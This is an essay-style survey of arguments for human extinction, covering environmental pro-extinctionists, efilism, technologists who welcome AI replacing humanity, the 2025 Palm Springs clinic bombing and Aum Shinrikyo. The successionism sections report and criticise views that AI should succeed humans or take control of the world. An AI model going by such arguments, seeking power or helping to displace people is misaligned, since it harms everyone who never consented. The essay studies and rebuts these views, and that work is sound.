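A few academics have taken up the ecological case, usually with more attention to individual animals. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (2018), the American philosopher Todd May answered that it would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to a tragic hero such as King Lear, who does something seriously wrong but keeps our sympathy. We cause animals enormous suffering through climate change, the spread of our population and factory farming, but we also bring art, science and a capacity for wonder that would vanish with us.

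To weigh human art and science against the animal suffering we cause, May first asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works. He thinks even one innocent person would be too many. If a bomb threatened the Louvre, few rescuers would save the paintings and leave the visitors. May then asks how much animal suffering our art and science could justify. He argues that we already cause far more than they could reasonably justify, unless animals matter vastly less than people do.

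The Shakespeare case is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people would also refuse to kill one person to save five others, although they think five deaths are worse than one. Their refusal reflects a view about what we may do to a person, so it doesn't show how much they value the alternative. The Louvre case avoids this problem, but it compares lives only with paintings, while extinction would also prevent the friendships, pleasures and ordinary happiness of future people. May's later book, *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), grants that most human lives are well worth living, in passages quoted by Delight Springs.

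May's conclusion also depends on a forecast. He saw no reason to think that the harmful practices would diminish "any time soon", but extinction is permanent. If people closed the last factory farm in 200 years, the balance of good and harm over the following million years could be very different. A reply to him, Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018), proposes that people stop destroying the world instead.

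May takes that alternative seriously. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, *Should We Go Extinct?* considers ending factory farming, restricting animal experiments and reducing the population, in the hope that everyone might one day agree that we should not go extinct. *Making Space for the Question in Should We Go Extinct* (Chicago Review of Books, 2024) notes that May never fully answers his title question. He does distinguish living people, who would lose much by dying, from future people, who would lose nothing by never existing, so the extinction he considers is a dying-extinction.

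Patricia MacCormack, a professor of continental philosophy at Anglia Ruskin University in England, is less hesitant. In a passage quoted by the New York Review of Books, her book *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020) argues that the human should end both as an idea that places people above other creatures and "actually as a species". Anglia Ruskin University's *Manifesto sets out radical solution to the ecological crisis facing the Earth* (2020) describes this extinction as a gradual phasing out that we should embrace. Stephen Alexander's critical review, *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*, reports that she presents the book as a work of joy and of "radical compassion" for all life on Earth.

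MacCormack's two aims are hard to reconcile. If humans have no special rank among animals, it is unclear why they alone should disappear. She could answer that only humans do this much damage and only humans can understand the reasons for stopping, but that would give them a special moral position. The university also says that she asks in her book what benefit human life brings to the Earth. People don't apply that test to other animals, such as tigers. If other creatures are valuable without being useful, compassion for all life should include humans on the same terms.

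### Is wild nature worth saving?

After people left the land around Chernobyl, it became what Knight calls a "de facto wildlife preserve", which he counts as a success. An efilist would care about how the animals there live and die, and would see each new generation as more creatures that can starve or be eaten.

Suppose a forest gains 1,000 deer after the last humans die. The animals' total well-being rises by 2,000 if an average deer's life is worth +2, and falls by 2,000 if it is worth −2. Knight wants the deer back either way, because he values wild species and their freedom to live and evolve. Efilists think the value is negative, so they believe the recovery Knight hopes for would make the world worse.

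May objects to the suffering that humans cause, but the same suffering is just as bad for an animal when a parasite causes it. He concedes that nature is no "Valhalla of peace and harmony" but replies that no other creature's predation is as deep or as widespread as ours. Even if that is true, it does not show that animals would suffer less in total without us. Human extinction would end factory farming, but it would also make room for more wild animals, and May would need to show that their lives are good enough to make the change an improvement.

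The two movements also differ on when humans should die out. Efilists need people to survive until they have ended all other sentient life, since no other species could do it. If Knight's volunteers brought about human extinction first, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to stop it. In 1991, well before efilism had a name, Knight called people who worked for the extermination of all life "misdirected".

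Some of Knight's followers seem not to have noticed the conflict. Cherwell's *The case for human extinction* quotes a VHEMT subscriber, Diane Brandy, who says that "life is a net negative" and that "existence perpetuates suffering". If she means all life, she has no reason to welcome the spread of wilderness that the movement promises. Adding the ecological argument to the efilist one can't strengthen the case for human extinction, because the ecological argument depends on wild nature being good enough to be worth our extinction, while the efilist argument depends on it containing so much suffering that it ought to end.

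## Why do some technologists accept humanity's replacement by machines?

Pessimists, efilists and Les Knight's volunteers want humanity to end because of the suffering in life or the damage people do. Some technologists reach a similar conclusion out of hope. They think machines could one day live better lives than humans, or achieve more, and that humanity should make way for them.

Like Sidgwick and Parfit, these technologists think a future with nobody in it would waste an enormous amount of value, but they don't think humans have to be the ones who enjoy it. An efilist would see the technologists' ideal future as a catastrophe, because it would fill the universe with new minds that might suffer.

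### Mind children and worthy successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared intelligent machines to children in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected them to inherit our culture instead of our genes. They would work for us for a time, he wrote, then set out on their own while we, "their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us.

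Moravec compares intelligent machines to children. Parents often hope their children will surpass them, and they expect their children to outlive them. But many people accept their own deaths partly because other people will carry on, and Moravec's comparison doesn't show that machines could take over that role.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from trial, error and reward. In a 2025 interview he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

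1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people disagree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton predicts that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI, and he accepts that the outcome could be good or bad. He welcomes this transfer of power for a separate reason. Plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it quickly. Sutton regards the change from copying to design as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, and thinks we should be proud of causing it.

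In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February 2026 talk, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the universe's inevitable next step, "in which case it should be embraced". But a great transition can also be a disaster. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs opened a new stage in the history of life, but the dinosaurs had no reason to embrace it. Patel made a similar point about Russia in the early 1900s, where someone who wanted the tsar gone still had good reason to ask what would come next.

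According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argues that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If they can be wronged, that is a reason to free them or not to build them, but it doesn't require anyone to give them control of the world.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks people to welcome only a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk he gave at a symposium in New York in September 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine, we should let it. He saw the alternative as tying our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

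But a torch can light another without going out, so although Faggella's image is a reason to create new kinds of minds, he needs a further reason for humans to disappear.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), supplies that reason. His argument has five premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important feature of human minds, including consciousness.
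2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human shortcomings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. We should make the lives of future generations much better whenever the cost to us is fairly small, even if that changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so replacement would not cost living people much.

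Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. He imagines people having artificial offspring instead of natural ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't want to bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or merely good.

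Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a more familiar principle. Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet. Yet our energy policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed under a different policy. They can't say that we made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, Shiller reasons, future well-being must matter even when our choices determine who will exist. He sees no good reason to hold that we shouldn't lower future well-being for a small gain to ourselves, yet deny that we should favour raising it at a small sacrifice.

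Suppose the same resources could support either 100 people with a well-being of 60 each or 100 artificial creatures with a well-being of 90 each. Choosing the creatures would produce a total well-being of 9,000 instead of 6,000. The 100 people would lose nothing, because they would never exist.

Shiller compares his principle to a rule that parents should choose the child who is likely to have the best life. But a couple who should choose the healthier of two possible children don't have to give up having children and donate their savings to a family whose children would be even happier. Shiller would say that the artificial creatures would be our children too, but whether they would be is one of the main questions in this dispute.

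He also argues that benefits to future people must count for something, because otherwise we could never adopt a policy that did them great good and a little harm. But benefits could justify small harms without giving us a reason to produce those benefits. The fun of a school trip can justify its small risks, although nobody had to organise the trip.

Shiller answers three objections to replacing humanity. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life meaningful. He replies that we could design creatures with the best amount of both, which evolution is unlikely to have given us. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks starting afresh would be easier than repairing bodies not designed for it, and improved humans would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied,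 and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve anything valuable about the species.

If those communities remained, humanity would not go extinct. If they used 0.1% of all resources, their disappearance would raise the successors' share only from 99.9% to 100%. A strict maximiser would still want the last 0.1%, but anyone who values the human species even a little for its own sake could leave that share to the communities.

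In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures, which would also end the suffering of wild animals. Efilists would support eradicating animal life. Many other readers will take the proposal as a sign that one of the premises is wrong, and Shiller invites sceptics to treat his argument that way. He suggests they could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have, that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or that we owe much to future generations.

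### What Page, Thiel and Musk have said

Sutton, Faggella and Shiller stated their views publicly, but Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly made the most famous remark on the subject in private. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life, at a meeting in 2015. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

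Musk testified to this under oath, but he was describing a conversation from about eleven years earlier, and the testimony supported his account of why he helped to found OpenAI. The physicist Max Tegmark also remembers Page arguing with Musk in 2015, and Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him recalling that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Someone could believe that and still want humans to survive, so Tegmark's recollection supports only part of Musk's account, and neither recollection is a statement from Page himself.

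The evidence about the technology investor Peter Thiel is better, because the New York Times published his words. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and added that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes." He then said he would also like us "to radically solve these problems" (The Nation, 2025). He went on to talk about overcoming death.

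Torres (2025) notes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Douthat had just mentioned people who see AI as a way to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine, so Thiel may have hesitated over how much humans should change. When they discussed uploading minds to computers, Thiel said, "I'd rather have my body." Torres strongly opposes Thiel's vision but accepts that Thiel does not appear to want separate AIs to replace us. Thiel's hesitation is therefore weak evidence that he wants humans to die out.

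Musk's own position has become less clear. In April 2026 he told the jury he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. On 5 October he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post along with alarmed replies, including one from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The comparison suggests that humanity's purpose is to start something more important. But Musk didn't write that people should disappear, and a bootloader can stay on a computer after the main software has started.

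Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This expresses indifference to whether minds are biological rather than a wish for biological minds to end. A researcher at a major AI company went further, telling Vox's reporter over drinks after the New York symposium that he would be "okay with it" if no humans survived. He spoke anonymously, so readers can't ask him how seriously he meant it. His reason was that AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on.

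### Is replacement a form of extinction?

In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres counts people who want machines to replace us as a third group of pro-extinctionists, alongside the pessimists and radical environmentalists. All three groups expect a better world once *Homo sapiens* is gone, but only this one requires a successor.

These technologists usually reply that descendants of a different kind would continue humanity. *Homo sapiens* descended from earlier species, and few people regard that as a tragedy. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something alien and horrifying.

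What we call the machines wouldn't change what survives. A library contains human writing, but nobody would think humanity had survived because its libraries had. Kinship also doesn't guarantee a good future. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would resemble them. The reply is stronger if the successors would share what people value in human life, such as friendship, humour and curiosity, and would remember us as more than raw material.

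The essay *Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacement even by excellent successors. Its author would prefer our actual descendants to spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total well-being. The author would still try to build a worthy AI successor as a last resort if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes between building separate AIs that displace us and turning ourselves into posthumans. Many technologists who reject the first want the second, for instance by uploading their minds. Moravec thought a person would survive the transfer because a person is a pattern, not a particular body. Torres objects that computers could run two copies of an uploaded mind, one in France and one in China, but one person can't be in both places at once. This is a good reason to deny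 that both copies would be the original person. But Parfit argued that what we care about in survival might continue without strict identity. If so, an upload could preserve much of what matters even if it were someone else.

Torres also distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace ordinary humans from those who want the two to coexist. Torres expects coexistence to fail, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources. That may be right, and people who hope for coexistence should explain what would keep it from failing. But someone who wants humans to survive but misjudges the danger isn't a pro-extinctionist. Torres belonged to this movement from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), and so knows it well, but sometimes treats the possible results of its members' plans as their goals.

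Handing control to AI is different again, because humans could lose power and survive. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an AI developer who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but thinks it is much better than everyone dying. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recently denied that he or his company supports such a handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's writing can reasonably be read as supporting one. Even if Williams is right, supporting a handover is not the same as supporting extinction.

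### Would the successors be conscious?

If the successors felt nothing, Faggella's flame would go out. They might build telescopes and fill the galaxy with machinery, but nobody would enjoy any of it. On Shiller's theory, replacing humans with such machines would end lives of great value and put nothing of value in their place.

Shiller argues that if artificial neurons did the same work as natural ones, in the same arrangement, the resulting creatures would behave as we do, and we would have good reason to think they felt as we do. This gives some support to the idea that careful copies of the brain would have feelings, but less to the idea that AI systems with a different design would, especially those that learn to talk about feelings by imitating human writing.

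Suppose again that a human life is worth 60 and a successor's life would be worth 90 if it were conscious and 0 if it were not. Replacement has the higher expected value only if the chance of consciousness is above two-thirds. But if a conscious successor's life were worth 6,000, a chance just above 1% would be enough. A person who relied on this calculation could accept a risk of almost 99% that nobody would be left to experience anything. We could avoid that gamble by keeping humans alive until we understood consciousness better, and we would lose little of a future lasting millions of years.

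Consciousness might not be enough either. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander also wants humanity's successors to be distinct individuals and to have art, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to study physics, but might have none to make music. A single vast mind in constant mild pleasure could score highly on well-being and still lack most of what people hope to pass on.

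### Would living people have agreed?

Shiller rejects force, and Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But Sutton thinks succession will happen partly because nobody can organise humanity around a single plan, and if so, it will also happen to people who object. He calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, but a company that builds humanity's successor chooses the future for everyone else.

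Torres writes that nearly all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose a takeover by digital beings. Torres cites no survey, but the moral objection doesn't depend on the exact number, because even a large majority couldn't consent for everyone else.

Voluntary replacement would also be as hard to complete as the voluntary extinction Knight hopes for, because a few couples who kept having children could prevent it. Shiller's peaceful version therefore needs nearly everyone in every generation to agree, whereas a few careless companies might cause a violent version without anyone else's consent.

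### Can value pass from humans to machines?

If only total well-being matters, it makes no difference who enjoys it, and the same reasoning could require killing people to make room for happier beings, as in Knutsson's cases against classical utilitarianism. Shiller avoids that result by limiting the harm to living people, but he still assumes that better creatures could take humanity's future place in the world without loss.

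The Vox article answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is true, but conscious successors would also be valuable to themselves, so the answer doesn't show that their lives would be worth less than ours. It does show that their happiness wouldn't compensate us, just as a stranger's good fortune doesn't compensate a bereaved parent.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a better reason for resisting replacement. He argued that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could swap it for something more valuable. Someone can love an old family house and still accept that a better one is possible. Shiller asks sceptics to name a valuable human feature that machines could not have, but on Cohen's view they don't have to. Still, we should sometimes replace a valued thing when the gain is great enough, and Cohen's view doesn't tell us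 how great the gain must be.

Shiller suspects that such attachments are a bias like racism or sexism, and Page reportedly made the same accusation as an insult. It would be a bias to think a conscious machine's pain mattered less just because the machine wasn't human. But treating other beings fairly doesn't require us to disappear for their benefit. You can respect your neighbours as equals and still refuse to give up your house to them, even if they would enjoy it more than you do.

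## When has this reasoning led to violence?

Nearly everyone discussed so far wanted humanity to end, or to give way to machines, without anyone killing others. In May 2025 a man who shared the efilists' beliefs bombed a fertility clinic in California. Pozzoli notes that nobody had previously linked efilism to violent extremism. Thirty years earlier the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo had murdered people while teaching that death could benefit them, though it did not want humanity to die out.

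### The Palm Springs bombing

On the morning of 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside the American Reproductive Centers clinic in Palm Springs. The blast killed him and injured four others. According to Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025), all four had left hospital by the next day, and the clinic lost no eggs or embryos.

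The Palm Springs Post's *One year after the Palm Springs bombing* (2026) describes Sean Bates, who was working in the hotel across the street from the clinic when the blast blew in its windows. A year later he still had chronic pain and could not work. He had twice become homeless, and a state board had just refused him compensation. The clinic has kept treating patients. Rosen (2026) reports in *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Begins Rebuild One Year After Bombing* that it hopes to reopen its building in early 2027.

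The FBI called the bombing terrorism. Akil Davis, who led its Los Angeles office, said the bomber had "nihilistic ideations" and had deliberately targeted the clinic (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). A spokeswoman added that the bureau was examining evidence of antinatalist views. Truthdig believes this was the first time an official FBI crime report had used the word "antinatalist". In June, the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributed the attack more specifically to the belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that non-existence is best.

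The bomber left a short text and a recording. He called himself a promortalist, but Pozzoli finds that he used "promortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably, and that his hope of ridding the planet of life was efilist. He chose a fertility clinic because it symbolised the creation of new people, and he said he wanted attention for ideas that few people had heard of.

Prosecutors also charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Kent, Washington. The Justice Department alleged that he shared the bomber's views, sent him materials for explosives and stayed at his home for two weeks in early 2025. Park flew to Europe four days after the attack. Polish authorities detained and deported him, and American officers arrested him when he landed in New York in early June. Park and the bomber had met in online forums for people who oppose procreation, according to Scripps News' *Man charged with supplying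 chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies* (2025).

Park died in federal custody in Los Angeles on 24 June. The Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* reports that the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. He had been awaiting trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### How Reddit and other antinatalists responded

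Reddit closed its efilism forum. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic*, the company cited rules against encouraging or glorifying violence. Reddit also removed copies of the bomber's text and recording and took steps to prevent reposts. The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* attributes the ban to Reddit's rules on self-harm, but the company's own statement is better evidence.

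The larger antinatalist forums stayed open. A moderator who ran several of them called the attack unjustifiable and immoral, said that people should make their own decisions about having children, and hoped that the clinic would rebuild.

Gary Mosher, the founder of efilism, blamed the bomber's state of mind. In a video that The Intercept quotes, he said that some people are lonely or "crazy", have "low investment in their existence" and are dangerous as a result. This may be true, but it is an awkward defence for Mosher because efilism teaches that existence is not worthwhile for anyone.

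In a reply in The Philosophical Salon, David Benatar complained that journalists had focused on the bomber's antinatalism, although promortalism has a much clearer connection to killing. He thinks that death is a serious harm and that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves whether life is still worth living. He added that Christians sometimes kill abortion providers and vegans sometimes turn violent, yet nobody concludes that people should stop advocating Christianity or veganism.

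This comparison shows that a violent follower does not refute a doctrine, but antinatalism may still have played a part in the attack. The bomber complained that nobody had asked for his consent to being born, which is a standard antinatalist argument. To justify the bombing, he also needed to believe that he could injure people without their consent, which Benatar's antinatalism forbids.

### Was the bomber a nihilist?

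The FBI began using the term "nihilistic violent extremism" in court papers in early 2025. The term covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society as a whole and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. KEYT reports that the definition also mentions corrupting and exploiting vulnerable people, often minors.

According to Beck, Hughes and Ware (2026) in the podcast interview *I'm angry that I exist*, the label in practice mostly refers to two kinds of online network. Networks of the first kind, the best known of which is 764, coerce children into sexual acts and self-harm. The other kind, the True Crime Community, celebrates school shooters, and some of its members imitate them. Seamus Hughes, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska Omaha, put the number of active FBI investigations at about 425 in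 March 2026 and expected it to keep rising. He thought the rise partly reflected officials' use of new terminology. Most of these cases have nothing to do with antinatalism, so the growing total is not evidence that efilism is becoming more dangerous.

Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, wants officials to stop using the category "nihilistic violent extremism" because it contradicts itself. A nihilist believes nothing has value or purpose, but the FBI's definition requires the offender to have goals. He also objects that the category groups neo-Nazis, who want a white supremacist society, with extortionists who mostly want status among their friends.

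Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, accept the idea of nihilistic violence but deny that the Palm Springs bombing is an example. In *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, published by Just Security, they contrast the bomber with a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed girls at his school. The Finnish boy apparently wrote that he wanted to do something significant and exciting. The bomber believed that in vitro fertilisation was wrong and that attacking a clinic would prevent suffering. He had also described nihilists as "sociopathic".

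The analysts are right about his beliefs. Someone who wants all life to end because suffering is so terrible thinks suffering matters enormously. Ending suffering is also a fairly definite aim, although Gizmodo considered "nihilism" a good description of a philosophy that would destroy humanity "for nebulous ends". Benatar also says that the bomber had values, though many were wrong and some important ones were missing.

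But the bomber's beliefs may not have been his only motive. Pozzoli shows that he wanted a large audience and copied the style of earlier attackers. The bomber also recommended writings attributed to the man who murdered 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. According to Pozzoli, he was trying to give himself a predecessor. If the writings are authentic, the Sandy Hook killer expressed sympathy for efilists but said he differed from them in several ways. The killer tried to destroy evidence before his attack and does not seem to have wanted to promote an ideology. His case is therefore poor evidence that antinatalist ideas had led to violence before the bombing.

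### How dangerous is efilism?

In *Killing for Nothing*, Baumgartner (2025) places the bombing and two recent school shootings in a growing pattern of attacks by people who despise human life. He groups efilism with No Lives Matter, a violent network influenced by neo-Nazism. But he also reports the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino's view that efilism differs from nihilism because it claims a moral duty to end suffering. If the groups have different aims and recruit in different places, we cannot use a rise in violence by one to predict what the other will do. Pozzoli warns more broadly of a growing and unpredictable threat from obscure ideologies, whose lone followers may copy one another's methods while sharing few beliefs.

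Shields, in *Efilist Bombing*, is more reassuring about efilism itself. She assesses movements by their intent and ability to commit violence, and judges that efilism lacks the intent and has little ability. She therefore rates the risk as low and sees the bombing as more an isolated case than the start of a campaign, though she thinks another lone believer could attack. Her judgement about intent fits the many efilists who only talk, but it is hard to reconcile with Pozzoli's finding that several prominent efilists have excused violence or called for it.

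No efilist is publicly known to have carried out another attack since the bombing, but this does little to settle the disagreement. Efilism was about 18 years old at the time of the bombing. If efilists attacked once every 18 years on average, and each attack was independent of the others, the chance of no attack in the following 18 months would be about 92%. If they attacked once every three years, it would still be about 61%.

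We can't work out a reliable rate per believer either, because it depends on whom we count as a believer. The closed Reddit forum had about 12,000 members. If we count both the bomber and Park, whose guilt no court established, the rate is one in 6,000. At that rate, a country as large as the United States would have more than 50,000 people involved in bombings, so efilists would seem unusually dangerous. If there are only 300 committed efilists, which is consistent with Émile Torres's rough estimate, the rate is one in 150. If we instead count the 230,000 members of Reddit's antinatalist forum, it is one in 115,000.

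All these figures are also flawed because people started counting efilists only after one of them had carried out an attack. Almost any small group would look dangerous if we chose it because a member had been violent. If one member of a 50-person chess club committed a murder, that would not mean 2% of chess players are murderers.

The evidence supports Shields's view that there is no organised efilist campaign. But there is too little of it to show how likely another lone attack is, and a single attack could kill many people.

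### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, which Shoko Asahara founded in Japan in the 1980s, was far deadlier. In 1989 its members murdered a follower who wanted to leave, then a lawyer working against the group, along with his wife and baby son. Its nerve gas attack in Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and another on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least 13 and injured thousands. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

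Senior members included a heart surgeon and graduates in physics and chemistry from some of Japan's best universities. They believed Asahara despite their training, which gave the group abilities that a lone believer would have lacked.

Asahara justified killing with a doctrine he called *poa*. In Tibetan Buddhism, a similar word refers to a practice that guides a dying person's consciousness towards a better rebirth. Asahara extended it to murder, teaching that people who live badly build up bad karma and suffer for it in later lives, and that an enlightened guru can see this. By this reasoning, a guru who has such a person killed stops them from building up more bad karma and sends them to a better rebirth. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, described the idea as altruistic murder.

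A strict negative utilitarian can also regard a painless murder as a benefit to the victim, as Smart pointed out, but for a different reason from Asahara's. If a man would otherwise live another 30 years, the negative utilitarian would say that killing him painlessly spares him the illness and grief of those years, and that nothing comes after death. Asahara would have said that it prevents 30 years of bad karma and sends him on to a better life. Asahara's reason depends on rebirth, while the negative utilitarian's needs no afterlife and gets weaker if there is one in which the man could suffer.

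Followers also had no way to check Asahara's judgement, since supposedly only he could see a victim's karma. By contrast, anyone can examine an argument about suffering and ask, for instance, whether it ignores happiness. The killings were supposed to help the victims, but the victims were often people who threatened the group. Japanese courts found that its leaders ordered the subway attack to disrupt an expected police raid.

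Aum did not want humanity to die out either. Asahara predicted a catastrophic war that his followers would survive to build a new society. But the group does show that intelligent people can come to regard killing as a kindness to the victim. Compassion, which normally holds people back from murder, can then seem like a reason to commit it.

### What turned these beliefs into violence?

Pessimists, antinatalists and efilists have argued for their views for generations, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. So the beliefs they share with the Palm Springs bomber cannot alone explain his attack. His case and Aum's had several other things in common.

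One factor in the violence was the belief that overriding other people's consent was acceptable. The bomber injured people without their consent, although he was angry that nobody had asked for his before he was born. He described promortalism as the view that death should come "sooner rather than later" and preferably peacefully, which doesn't justify attacking others. Aum's members were told by their guru that they could override consent. This belief alone isn't enough to produce violence, since the Gaia Liberation Front endorsed forced extinction and is not known to have attacked anybody.

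The attackers also felt that they had to act soon, but pessimism doesn't imply a deadline. If animals have suffered for hundreds of millions of years, someone who wants to end all suffering can take a few decades to persuade people. An efilist could reply that each day of delay means more suffering, but that is a reason to act quickly only if acting would help. The bombing isn't known to have prevented any births, and it caused more suffering. Aum's leaders had more immediate reasons for haste, since they believed that a world war was imminent and knew that the police were coming for them.

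Isolation also played a part, in that neither the bomber nor Aum's most committed members had anyone close by who would argue back. The bomber's father told the New York Times that he had not seen his son for ten years. The bomber complained that social media companies were censoring antinatalists and that he could no longer find people to talk to, though if prosecutors were right about Park, he had at least one companion who agreed with him. Aum's most committed members left their families to live in communes with hundreds of fellow believers. A person who posted a plan for violence in a large antinatalist forum would have met many people who shared his premises but thought his conclusion was monstrous.

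The bomber was also in a personal crisis. He wrote that the recent suicide of his closest friend had affected him more than he expected. He said he had borderline personality disorder, and The New Republic reports that he had long struggled with suicidal thoughts. Jacob Ware, another guest on the podcast with Hughes, said that most of the violent cases he had studied under the FBI's label ended in suicide, and that loneliness, bullying and violence at home were common in the attackers' histories.

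Most people who are grieving, mentally ill or suicidal never hurt anyone else. Suicidal crises often pass, and people can get help during one, for example by calling or texting 988 in the United States. A crisis also doesn't explain why the bomber chose a fertility clinic. His beliefs explain that choice well, but they don't explain as well why he became violent at all, since thousands of people had read the same arguments. His father said that the bomber burned down the family's home at age nine, probably long before he came across efilism.

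The New Republic looks for social causes, such as debt, climate change and the cost of living. It cites a study in which 60% of Americans could not afford a minimal quality of life. If that is right, about 200 million people are in that position, and almost none of them become terrorists. Hardship may make bleak philosophies more attractive, but we can't use it to predict which of their readers will turn violent.

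Personal crisis fits Aum less well. Not all of its scientists joined because of a private disaster, and by 1995 the whole group was in crisis. Nobody could use this list to predict who will attack next, because it draws on only two cases and we picked the features after the fact. Many peaceful people are also isolated, in distress or convinced that time is short.

A person's specific beliefs may still matter in a crisis. An antinatalist who thinks that nobody may harm people without their consent has a reason not to attack, however desperate or angry they feel. An efilist who cares only about total suffering has such a reason only if they judge that violence would cause more suffering than it prevents. That judgment is easy to make when calm, but someone who is grieving, angry and surrounded by people who agree with them may well get it wrong.

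## Who accepts these conclusions, and do intelligence and education protect against them?

Psychologists have asked members of the public whether they agree with antinatalist arguments and how bad they think human extinction would be, but nobody has counted the people who want humanity to end. The research provides some information about who finds these views attractive, and very little about whether intelligence or education makes people less likely to accept them.

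Researchers don't agree on who counts as an antinatalist. *The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland*, which reports a survey of 1,240 people in January 2022, classifies 38% of them as antinatalists because they had no children and wanted none. Many people who don't want children have no objection to other people having them, so this figure doesn't measure how many Poles think having children is wrong.

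### Who agrees with antinatalist arguments?

Schönegger (2021), in *What’s up with anti-natalists?*, carried out the first study of how antinatalist views relate to personality. In February 2020 he recruited 276 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 30 cents each. They rated four statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

- Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure makes it wrong to bring people into existence.
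- It is better not to exist, because only people who exist can suffer, so having children is wrong.
- Humans do so much harm to one another, to animals and to the environment that having children is wrong.
- People who believe their child will have a miserable life should not have children.

Schönegger excluded 82 people who could not summarise what they had read. On average, the remaining 194 disagreed with the first two statements (2.52 each), were close to neutral on the third (2.93) and agreed slightly with the fourth (3.20).

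The participants also filled in questionnaires about depression and the "dark triad" of personality traits: psychopathy (here, being callous and impulsive), Machiavellianism (being cynical and manipulative) and narcissism (being vain and self-important). The questionnaires measure tendencies in ordinary people and do not diagnose a disorder.

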